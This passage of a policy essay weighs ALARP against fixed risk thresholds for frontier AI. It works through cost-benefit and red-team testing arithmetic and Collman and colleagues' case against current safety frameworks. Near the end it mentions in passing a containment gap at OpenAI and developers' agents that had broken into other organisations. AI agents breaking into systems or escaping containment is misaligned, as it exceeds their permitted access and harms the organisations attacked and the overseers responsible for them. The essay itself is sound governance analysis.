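These gaps make risk harder to estimate and also affect what ALARP permits. Suppose that a model has a one in 100 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or £100m at £1m per death. The only remaining known safeguard would cut the risk by 1% and cost £50m a year. Its benefit is £1m a year, so even with a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would not have to spend more than £10m a year on it and could reject it.

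The risk is then ALARP, although it is 50 times HSE's limit for major industrial accidents. The developer passes the test because nobody has invented a better safeguard. In a new field with few known safeguards, a developer can reach this point quickly. Someone therefore has to decide whether the risk is tolerable at all before anyone considers the cost of reducing it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how to set such a limit. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be, unlike the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks. The paper treats ALARP as a different kind of criterion for accepting risk. It argues that risk thresholds are better in principle because they directly address what people care about and make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk. But estimates of AI risk are still very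 unreliable, and a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds and choose the safeguards that apply at each. This requires a model of how harm would occur. Ziosi and colleagues describe later work by Murray and colleagues, who break an attack into steps, estimate how likely each would be without AI, and use test results to estimate how much an AI model changes those chances. They have applied the method to nine cybersecurity risks.

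A simple version shows how a ceiling could become a requirement that testers can check. Suppose the ceiling for one kind of attack is one in 5,000 a year. Experts estimate that two groups a year will seriously seek the model's help, and that one in 20 of those that get it will carry out an attack they could not otherwise have managed. If s is the chance that a group gets past the safeguards, the expected number of attacks a year is

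2 × s × 1/20 = s/10

To stay under the ceiling, s must be no more than one in 500. Testers could support that figure at 95% confidence if about 1,500 realistic attempts all failed. If there are really 20 groups a year, s must be no more than one in 5,000, and testers would need about 15,000 attempts, all failing. The result still depends on guesses, but other people can see and dispute them. Engineers derive safety integrity levels from a tolerable accident rate in much the same way.

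Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. That caution is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it makes their thresholds weaker than HSE's upper limit, because a company could exceed one and cite other considerations. They also leave open how much a threshold should depend on the cost of safeguards. If a regulator raises a threshold because safeguards are expensive, cost determines both whether a risk is tolerable and whether the developer has done enough to reduce it, so the threshold no longer offers separate protection.

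### The case against using ALARP

Collman and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety frameworks, but much of their argument applies to ALARP too. Most projects can do only a bounded amount of harm. A bridge collapse may kill many people but not a billion, and the builders can estimate the worst outcome reasonably well. People drove mass-produced cars for more than 50 years before the three-point seat belt was invented. Society suffered heavy losses from that delay but could survive them. For frontier AI, Collman and colleagues put the upper bound at the extinction of all life on Earth, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

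ALARP suits projects whose possible harm is bounded, because experience gradually corrects its omissions. Its cost-benefit comparison covers only hazards that somebody has identified. If testers miss a dangerous ability, a safeguard against it appears to have no benefit, so the developer can refuse it however little it costs. An older industry would discover the mistake through an accident and add the safeguard afterwards. If the harm is unbounded, the first accident could leave no chance to do so. A developer could therefore satisfy ALARP for every hazard on its list while the total risk was far too high, and calling the risk ALARP would make its decision look more careful than it was.

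Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. None of the five frameworks they reviewed, in versions up to March 2025, provided for estimating the probability of the risks. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause. OpenAI's two halts in 2026 show that a leading company will sometimes stop, but OpenAI decided for itself when to start again and did not publish a figure for the risk it was accepting.

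This is a convincing argument against treating ALARP as permission to proceed, but a weaker one for dropping the duty to reduce risk altogether, because a ceiling has little effect on daily decisions when nobody can measure the risk. Suppose a regulator sets the ceiling for a global catastrophe at one in a million a year. A company estimates its risk at one in ten million, while Collman and colleagues consider disaster very likely. No test can settle the disagreement. If the ceiling is the only rule, the company will carry on and have no reason to add another safeguard, since it already believes it complies.

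Under ALARP, the company must add the safeguard whichever estimate is right, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. If a developer spent £1bn a year on the computing it wanted to monitor, the same monitoring would cost £200m a year. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer could refuse only by showing that monitoring would prevent less than £20m of harm a year, which would be hard for a company whose agents had recently broken into other organisations.

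Pausing is also a safeguard, so ALARP can require it. In September, OpenAI knew its containment had a gap but had not yet confirmed that the gap was closed. An 11-day delay was not grossly disproportionate to that risk, even allowing for progress lost relative to competitors. An indefinite pause would be harder to require on these grounds, because the developer's losses grow every month while the benefit stays uncertain. Only a ceiling on risk could justify one. If the same ceiling applied to every leading developer, each would also lose less by stopping.

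A developer that cannot show its risk is below the ceiling should not be able to justify a release by saying it has run out of practicable safeguards. If it releases anyway, it still has a duty to add safeguards and to justify each one it refuses.
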